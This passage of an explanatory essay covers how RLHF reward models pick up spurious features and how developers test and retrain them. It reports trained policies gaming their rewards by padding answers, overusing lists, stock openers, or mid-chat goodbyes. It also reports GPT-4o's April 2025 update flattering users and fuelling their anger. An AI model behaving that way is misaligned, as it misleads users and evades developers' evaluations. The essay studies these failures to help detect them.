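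*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports such failures on three benchmark tasks. The learned rewards had high test accuracy but produced poor policies when optimised, even with large amounts of preference data. The paper instead stresses collecting data that cover more situations and asking people for more judgements while the reward model is learning.

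Eisenstein and colleagues found correlates in language models that would have been hard to predict from the data. After reinforcement learning for helpful chat, about half of the policy's answers contained lists when the training target was any one of three reward models in a group of five, or the group's average. Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data, so a developer who checked whether raters favoured lists would have found no preference.

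On the summarising task, raters had preferred slightly longer summaries. Training doubled both the length of the summaries and the longest sequence of text they shared with the source. When the team trained a policy for factual accuracy instead, its summaries became shorter and dropped many of their numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. All the reward models in the group gave such summaries higher scores, so their agreement was not evidence that the summaries were better.

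### Editing one feature of an answer

The word-counting example involved padding an answer and scoring it again, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. This can distinguish between reward models with equal accuracy, such as two hypothetical models, C and D, that both rank 72% of the test pairs correctly.

| Pairs in the test | Share of all pairs | Model C's accuracy | Model D's accuracy |
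|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is longer | 60% | 72% | 90% |
| Answers are equally long | 20% | 72% | 55% |
| Preferred answer is shorter | 20% | 72% | 35% |
| All pairs | 100% | 72% | 72% |

Splitting the test set by length suggests that Model D favors longer answers, but the pairs in which the shorter answer won may be difficult for some unrelated reason. So the developer takes 100 answers, adds 100 words of padding to each, and scores them again. Model C's scores fall by 0.2 on average and Model D's rise by 0.8. The content is the same, so the padding must have caused the changes in score.

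With β at 0.5, ideal training against Model D would multiply the probability of a padded answer relative to the original by about five, compared with the starting policy (e^(0.8/0.5)). Training against Model C would reduce this relative probability by about a third. The test also needs few edits and no human ratings. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, 100 edits measure the average change to within about 0.2.

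The developer needs human ratings when it is not obvious how much the score should change. Suppose the developer turns paragraphs into bulleted lists and 60% of raters prefer the lists. Under Bradley-Terry, that preference corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A reward model that adds 1.2 for a list overrates lists by 0.8, and one that adds nothing underrates them by 0.4.

Flattery is a harder case because raters may like it too. A developer can add a compliment on the user's question to the start of each answer and see whether the score rises. But if raters do like the compliment, a reward model that scores it highly is predicting them correctly, and the developer has to decide whether the model should reward compliments.

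Holding quality fixed is also difficult. Turning an answer into a list removes the connecting words that show how its points relate, and shortening it may remove a useful caveat. If a language model makes the edits, its own style will appear in every edited version. One remedy is to have it rewrite each answer twice, once with the feature and once without, and compare the two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original.

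### Rewording

A rewording test changes the phrasing of an answer but keeps its meaning. The tester doesn't need to suspect a particular feature in advance, because a large change in score is a bad sign whatever causes it.

Suppose that readers find several rewordings of an answer equally good, but the reward model's scores for them have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are roughly normal, the highest of 16 will be about 0.9 above the average. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model is then predicting that 71% of raters would prefer the top-scoring rewording to an average one. A policy can therefore gain about 0.9 in proxy reward through word choice alone.

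Accuracy on a reworded test set may not reveal that rewording changes a reward model's scores. The model could rank 72% of pairs correctly both before and after rewording, but get different pairs right each time. D'Amour and colleagues warn that such averages can hide finer patterns, so they also compare the versions of each input directly. This comparison shows that the scores are unstable, but it doesn't show why.

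### Probing the model's internal representations

Most reward models convert a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h, and compute the score as a weighted sum of them. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied what information h contains. The researchers kept the reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from h how people had labelled the response, for example as harmful or harmless, correct or incorrect, succinct or verbose. They used six such tasks, each with about 1,000 test responses.

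On the easier version of the test, the best reward model averaged 79.6%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same family and size, averaged 75.2%. So most of what the probes detect is present in a model not trained to give scores.

Some individual results also look odd. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and two scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. The most likely explanation is that those probes gave every response the same label. If so, each score is the share of test responses with that label and isn't evidence about the reward models.

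A reward model may also contain information without using it. Suppose h has just two numbers, one for usefulness and one for verbosity. A reward model with weights of 1 and 0 ignores verbosity, while one with weights of 1 and 0.5 adds half a point for each unit of verbosity. A probe can read verbosity perfectly from both, but only the second would teach a policy to pad its answers.

Huo and colleagues try to find out what the score uses as well as what h contains. They group the values of h from labelled responses into clusters and measure how far a new response lies from the centre of each cluster. They take a short distance to the harmlessness clusters, for instance, as a sign that the score depends more on harmlessness. But distance measures resemblance, and in the two-number example a response can be at the centre of the verbose cluster even though verbosity has no effect on its score.

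The method has some predictive success. Huo and colleagues report that reward models with better probe results tended to produce better policies under PPO. When they used the distances to judge how far to trust each score, the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test, rose by 5.2 points over the baseline. An instrumentalist of Sober's kind could accept these results as a reason to use the probes while doubting Huo and colleagues' interpretation of the distances.

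### Building in readable features

A developer can supply features such as length and toxicity to a reward model separately, so that each has its own visible weight, instead of searching the finished model for signs of them. Oprea and Bâra (2026) did this in *Preference learning in shades of gray* with four features: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. They tested ten language models on Anthropic's published comparisons of helpful and harmless responses.

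The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Every model stayed below 0.74 with text alone, and the best reached 0.84 with the four features added.

Held-out accuracy rises when features help predict the choices, whether or not those features deserve their weight. If longer responses usually won in the data, a reward model given length as a direct input will predict the choices better, but it will also be easier to exploit with padding.

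The visible weights can also be misleading. In Oprea and Bâra's design, the score is the sum of three parts: one based on the text, one based on the four features, and one in which text and features interact. If the weight on length is 0.001 per word, 100 extra words add 0.1 through the feature part, but the total effect could be 0.8, because the text part can also detect length and the interaction may add more. To measure the total effect, the developer still has to lengthen some answers and score them.

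Oprea and Bâra also used two standard methods for explaining individual scores. SHAP credits each feature with the average change in the score when it is added to various combinations of the other features. LIME makes many small changes to one text and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. According to these methods, the scores depended more on supportive phrasing and safety in context than on isolated keywords. The four features had weak effects alone but mattered in combination. A LIME formula is reliable only for texts similar to the one it was fitted around, and a policy under training may soon produce quite different text.

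### Where inspection fails

As with padding, someone has to think of a feature before editing it, and it is easy to overlook combinations. A developer who tests 20 features one at a time hasn't tested any of the 190 pairs or 1,140 sets of three, and Oprea and Bâra's results suggest that combinations can matter when single features hardly do. An edit also covers a limited range, so adding 100 words to a 300-word answer doesn't test what happens at 3,000 words.

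Readable explanations have a different weakness. Even when an AI judge gives a suitable reason, unlike many of those Lai and colleagues examined, its verdict may not have depended on that reason. If the judge cites an answer's accuracy, the developer can test this by adding an error to the answer and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Friedman took a similar view of asking businessmen about their decisions. In a footnote, he called such surveys almost entirely useless for testing a hypothesis, but said they could be extremely valuable for suggesting why a prediction had failed. A developer can likewise use probes, SHAP values and written reasons to form suspicions about a model, then check them with edits and human ratings.

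Reading a trained policy's answers may be a better way to find suspect features than any of these. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists, the copying and the missing numbers by examining what their policies wrote. A developer can do the same with a trial policy, then write edits to test whether the reward model favors whatever has become unusually common in the policy's answers.

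## Checking the model again as training and use change what it must judge

Training keeps changing what the policy writes, so a developer's evidence about a reward model goes out of date during the run. After release, the people judging the answers may change as well.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long study of chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. People found the relationship-seeking chatbots engaging at first, but less so as they kept using them. The paper concludes that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually collect for training, overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour in the long run. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to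 choose an AI over a human next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so these experiments can't show whether the effect lasts.

A reward model fitted to first impressions would remain accurate on held-out first impressions in both cases.

### Stable and optimal predictions

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when using a model changes the data it has to predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and define two senses in which such a model can be best.

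A model is performatively stable if it predicts the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would, so retraining it on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when we judge each model on the data its own use would produce. We can therefore check stability by comparing models on fixed data, but to find the optimum we have to let the data change with the model.

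An example adapted from the paper shows how the two can differ. Suppose a streaming site displays the share of viewers it expects to like a film, and that viewers are somewhat suggestible. If the site displays 50%, then 70% of viewers like the film, and each extra point on the display raises the true share by 0.2 points. If the site displays 70%, then 74% of viewers like the film. When it retrains and displays 74%, the true share rises to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, both figures settle at 75%.

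| Displayed share | True share | Average squared error per viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal display is almost 7 points too high, but it has the lowest average error because seeing it leads more viewers to like the film, and viewers who mostly agree are easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, so a platform that tried to minimize that error would have a reason to make its users more predictable. A developer who wants to serve those users might well prefer the stable model.

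Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / s

Here ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, which gives it a single minimum. s limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εs/γ. In the film example, γ and s are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so each round cuts the distance to a fifth.

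Retraining may never settle if people react more sharply. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a traffic jam at 50% or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays clear, so the retrained model predicts no jam. Drivers then crowd onto the road and cause one, and the predictions keep alternating with each retraining.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) doesn't need a smooth response because it allows a random mixture of models. If an app displayed 49.9% on half the days and 50% on the others, jams would occur on half the days. The best single prediction would then be 50%, and both of the app's predictions are equal or very close to that. The mixture is stable, but it doesn't tell drivers much.

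Stable and optimal models are close to each other when using a model hardly changes the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, in general, a stable model can be far from optimal.

### What carries over to reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply these definitions to reward models. The developer trains a policy against a reward model, then fits the next reward model on that policy's answers. A reward model is stable if refitting it on labelled answers from its own policy leaves it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues reason that such a model would not be overoptimised. This holds even if raters never change their minds.

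They also warn that the condition for settling generally fails, since a small change in the reward model can change the policy a great deal. Their experiments used a KL penalty with β = 0.0001, and in the ideal solution, adding 0.001 to one answer's score would then multiply its odds about 22,000-fold. With β = 0.5, the same change would raise the odds by 0.2%. A strong penalty therefore makes the feedback loop more stable, but the theorem still wouldn't apply, because a neural network's loss does not have the single clear minimum it requires.

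A reward model can also be stable and still be wrong. Suppose it wrongly favors apologies, and training has taught the policy to open every answer with one. Both answers in every fresh pair will then contain an apology, so the raters' choices can't show whether people like apologies, and retraining on these pairs would leave the error in place. The developer can guard against this by keeping older comparisons in the training data or by adding answers from other policies.

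The original theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. This assumption fits poorly when people's tastes depend on the chatbots they have used before. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a "stateful" version, in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. If users' tastes change in this way, a developer can't assume that a reward model that suited them two years ago would suit them again.

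### Fresh labels on current answers

The most direct fix is to ask people to judge the answers the policy writes now. Bai and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2022, and Wolf and colleagues tested how well it works over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The team then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it.

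In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance if each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Fitting the reward model to the labels from all rounds worked best. This could be because the older answers were informative or because there were more labels. A version that drew on every round but kept the total number of labels fixed did only slightly better than one fitted to the newest labels alone, so the number of labels probably mattered more.

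Retraining the reward model did not always fix a policy that had already learned to exploit the old one. When a round continued from the last policy instead of restarting, the policy's answers had often lost so much variety that it could no longer find better ones. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer should therefore keep the starting policy and be prepared to discard a damaged one, even though this also discards whatever the damaged policy learned in earlier rounds.

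Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used much shorter rounds in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their system at Google DeepMind collected 64 comparisons at a time, adjusted the reward model and then the policy, and collected the next comparisons on the new policy's answers. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. The team expects the advantage to reach 1,000-fold at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond its data.

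Part of the gain comes from choosing which pairs of answers to label. The team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, and each made its own prediction. For every prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the system requested a label for whichever of the 120 possible pairs the 100 predictions varied on most. For example, when a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the system picked a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "Neutral". A label comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have been nearly useless.

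Both studies used a large reward model to supply the labels and to score the trained policies. They are therefore good evidence that fresh labels help a reward model keep agreeing with the labeller, but not that the labels are right. If people supplied the labels, they would also have to make new judgements throughout the run. At 64 comparisons per step, collecting 20,000 labels would take over 300 separate requests, and training would have to wait for each one.

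### Penalties that change during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried to update the reward as the policy changed, without new human labels. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their scores. It looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and could add one penalty to a list. A second language model checked every new answer against the list, and each match lowered the answer's score by 0.5 points. The system dropped a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggered it.

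The team trained one policy to reply to patients as a counsellor and another to write short stories. Separate benchmarks, on different scales, graded the results:

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

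Without penalties, about 60% of the counsellor's replies ended up beginning with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A rater who saw a single pair of replies would have no reason to object to an "Okay", which is harmless on its own. Seeing the fault requires reading many answers together, which the penalty writer did but the reward model could not do.

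The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so the policy may have learned to produce what that model rates highly. But the policy with penalties also did better when a different model, Kimi-K3, did the grading. A more basic limit, which Baldo and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method can penalise a habit only after the policy has started to show it.

They then tested whether they could repair the reward model itself. They took about 15,000 pairs in which one answer triggered a penalty and the other did not, added them to the original 30,000 comparisons and fitted a new reward model. Its held-out accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When they trained a policy against the new model, benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits the policy exploited were new.

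Accuracy did not help show whether the repair had worked in this experiment. But the experiment is weaker evidence about fresh human labels than it may seem, because no person judged the new pairs. The preferred answer in each pair was one that the old reward model had already scored highly, so any fault missing from the penalty list could pass into the new model.

Other systems also update the reward model without asking people. *Cooper* (2025) trains the reward model and the policy together and reports that this counters reward hacking. It can use rules that check answers against a reference, which give it information from outside the reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the policy's own answers during training to improve the reward model. Such methods may make better use of the original raters' judgments, but they cannot learn a preference that is absent from all their labels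 and rules.

### Combining reward models and stopping early

A developer who has retrained a reward model several times might combine the versions. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the models from earlier rounds and, separately, averaging their weights. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither method did much better than using the latest model alone. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores worked much better, as did taking the lowest score any model gave. By the fourth round, both came close to the results of pooling all the labels. Combining models requires no new human judgement, but it can't remove a fault they all share, such as the bias toward lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

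Stopping training early is the easiest repair. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling runs, the average late in training was 0.45 points higher with penalties than without. A developer who had trained on the reward model alone and stopped at the best checkpoint would have gained 0.30 points, two thirds of that difference. For the stories, the share is 60%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping because they use the same benchmark to choose the checkpoint and to grade it. Finding the right checkpoint may also require new human ratings.

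Stopping also gives up whatever further training could have achieved. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier versions of their continuous method collapsed after a certain number of steps. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse worked less well than changing the training rule. Their rule raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how far its predicted chance of winning is above or below one half. Adding a small positive constant to that signal prevented the collapse and let the policy keep improving.

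### Training on predicted hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the recommender's method of predicting engagement to Meta's chatbot, whose users can mark an answer with a heart. They trained a model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart.

The researchers' test of the reward model was excellent by Friedman's standard. They used the model to score answers from ten versions of the chatbot, none of which they had trained to earn hearts, and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95.

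They then trained three policies that differed only in this predictor's weight in the reward, and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight and by 28% with a larger one. Hearts are rare, so the larger rise means about 128 per 100,000 answers instead of 100. Scores from a separate helpfulness model fell by 4% and 16%.

The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% with the larger weight, and some users got repeated goodbyes mid-conversation. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and in the training data answers with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. This is causal Goodhart, because a satisfied user may both say goodbye and leave a heart, but ending the conversation does not make the user satisfied.

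The predictor was right that the new policies would earn more hearts, so its record on the ten earlier versions wasn't misleading about hearts. Han and colleagues reasonably recommend it for screening new releases, alongside checks on helpfulness and safety. But that record contained no information about what would get worse as a policy earned more hearts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

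The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report a comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

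Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

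OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, it had changed the model's system prompt in response to how the model behaved in use, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

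A defender of Friedman can fairly reply, as with the word-counting model, that OpenAI tested the prediction that users would like the new version but relied on the prediction that it would be good for them. OpenAI's account also gives no accuracy figures for its reward signals, so the episode is not direct evidence about held-out accuracy. It does show that a test with real users can miss the same problems the reward misses. The thumbs ratings and the trial results both came from users' immediate reactions, so agreement between them was weak evidence that the update was safe.

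OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how reliable a warning their unease was and shouldn't give it too much credit in hindsight.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when trials with users look good. It also planned, for some releases, to have volunteers try the model early and give direct feedback. The sycophancy tests target a fault OpenAI already knows about. Volunteers and testers are more likely to notice a fault nobody has thought to measure, but someone must be willing to delay a launch because of what they report.
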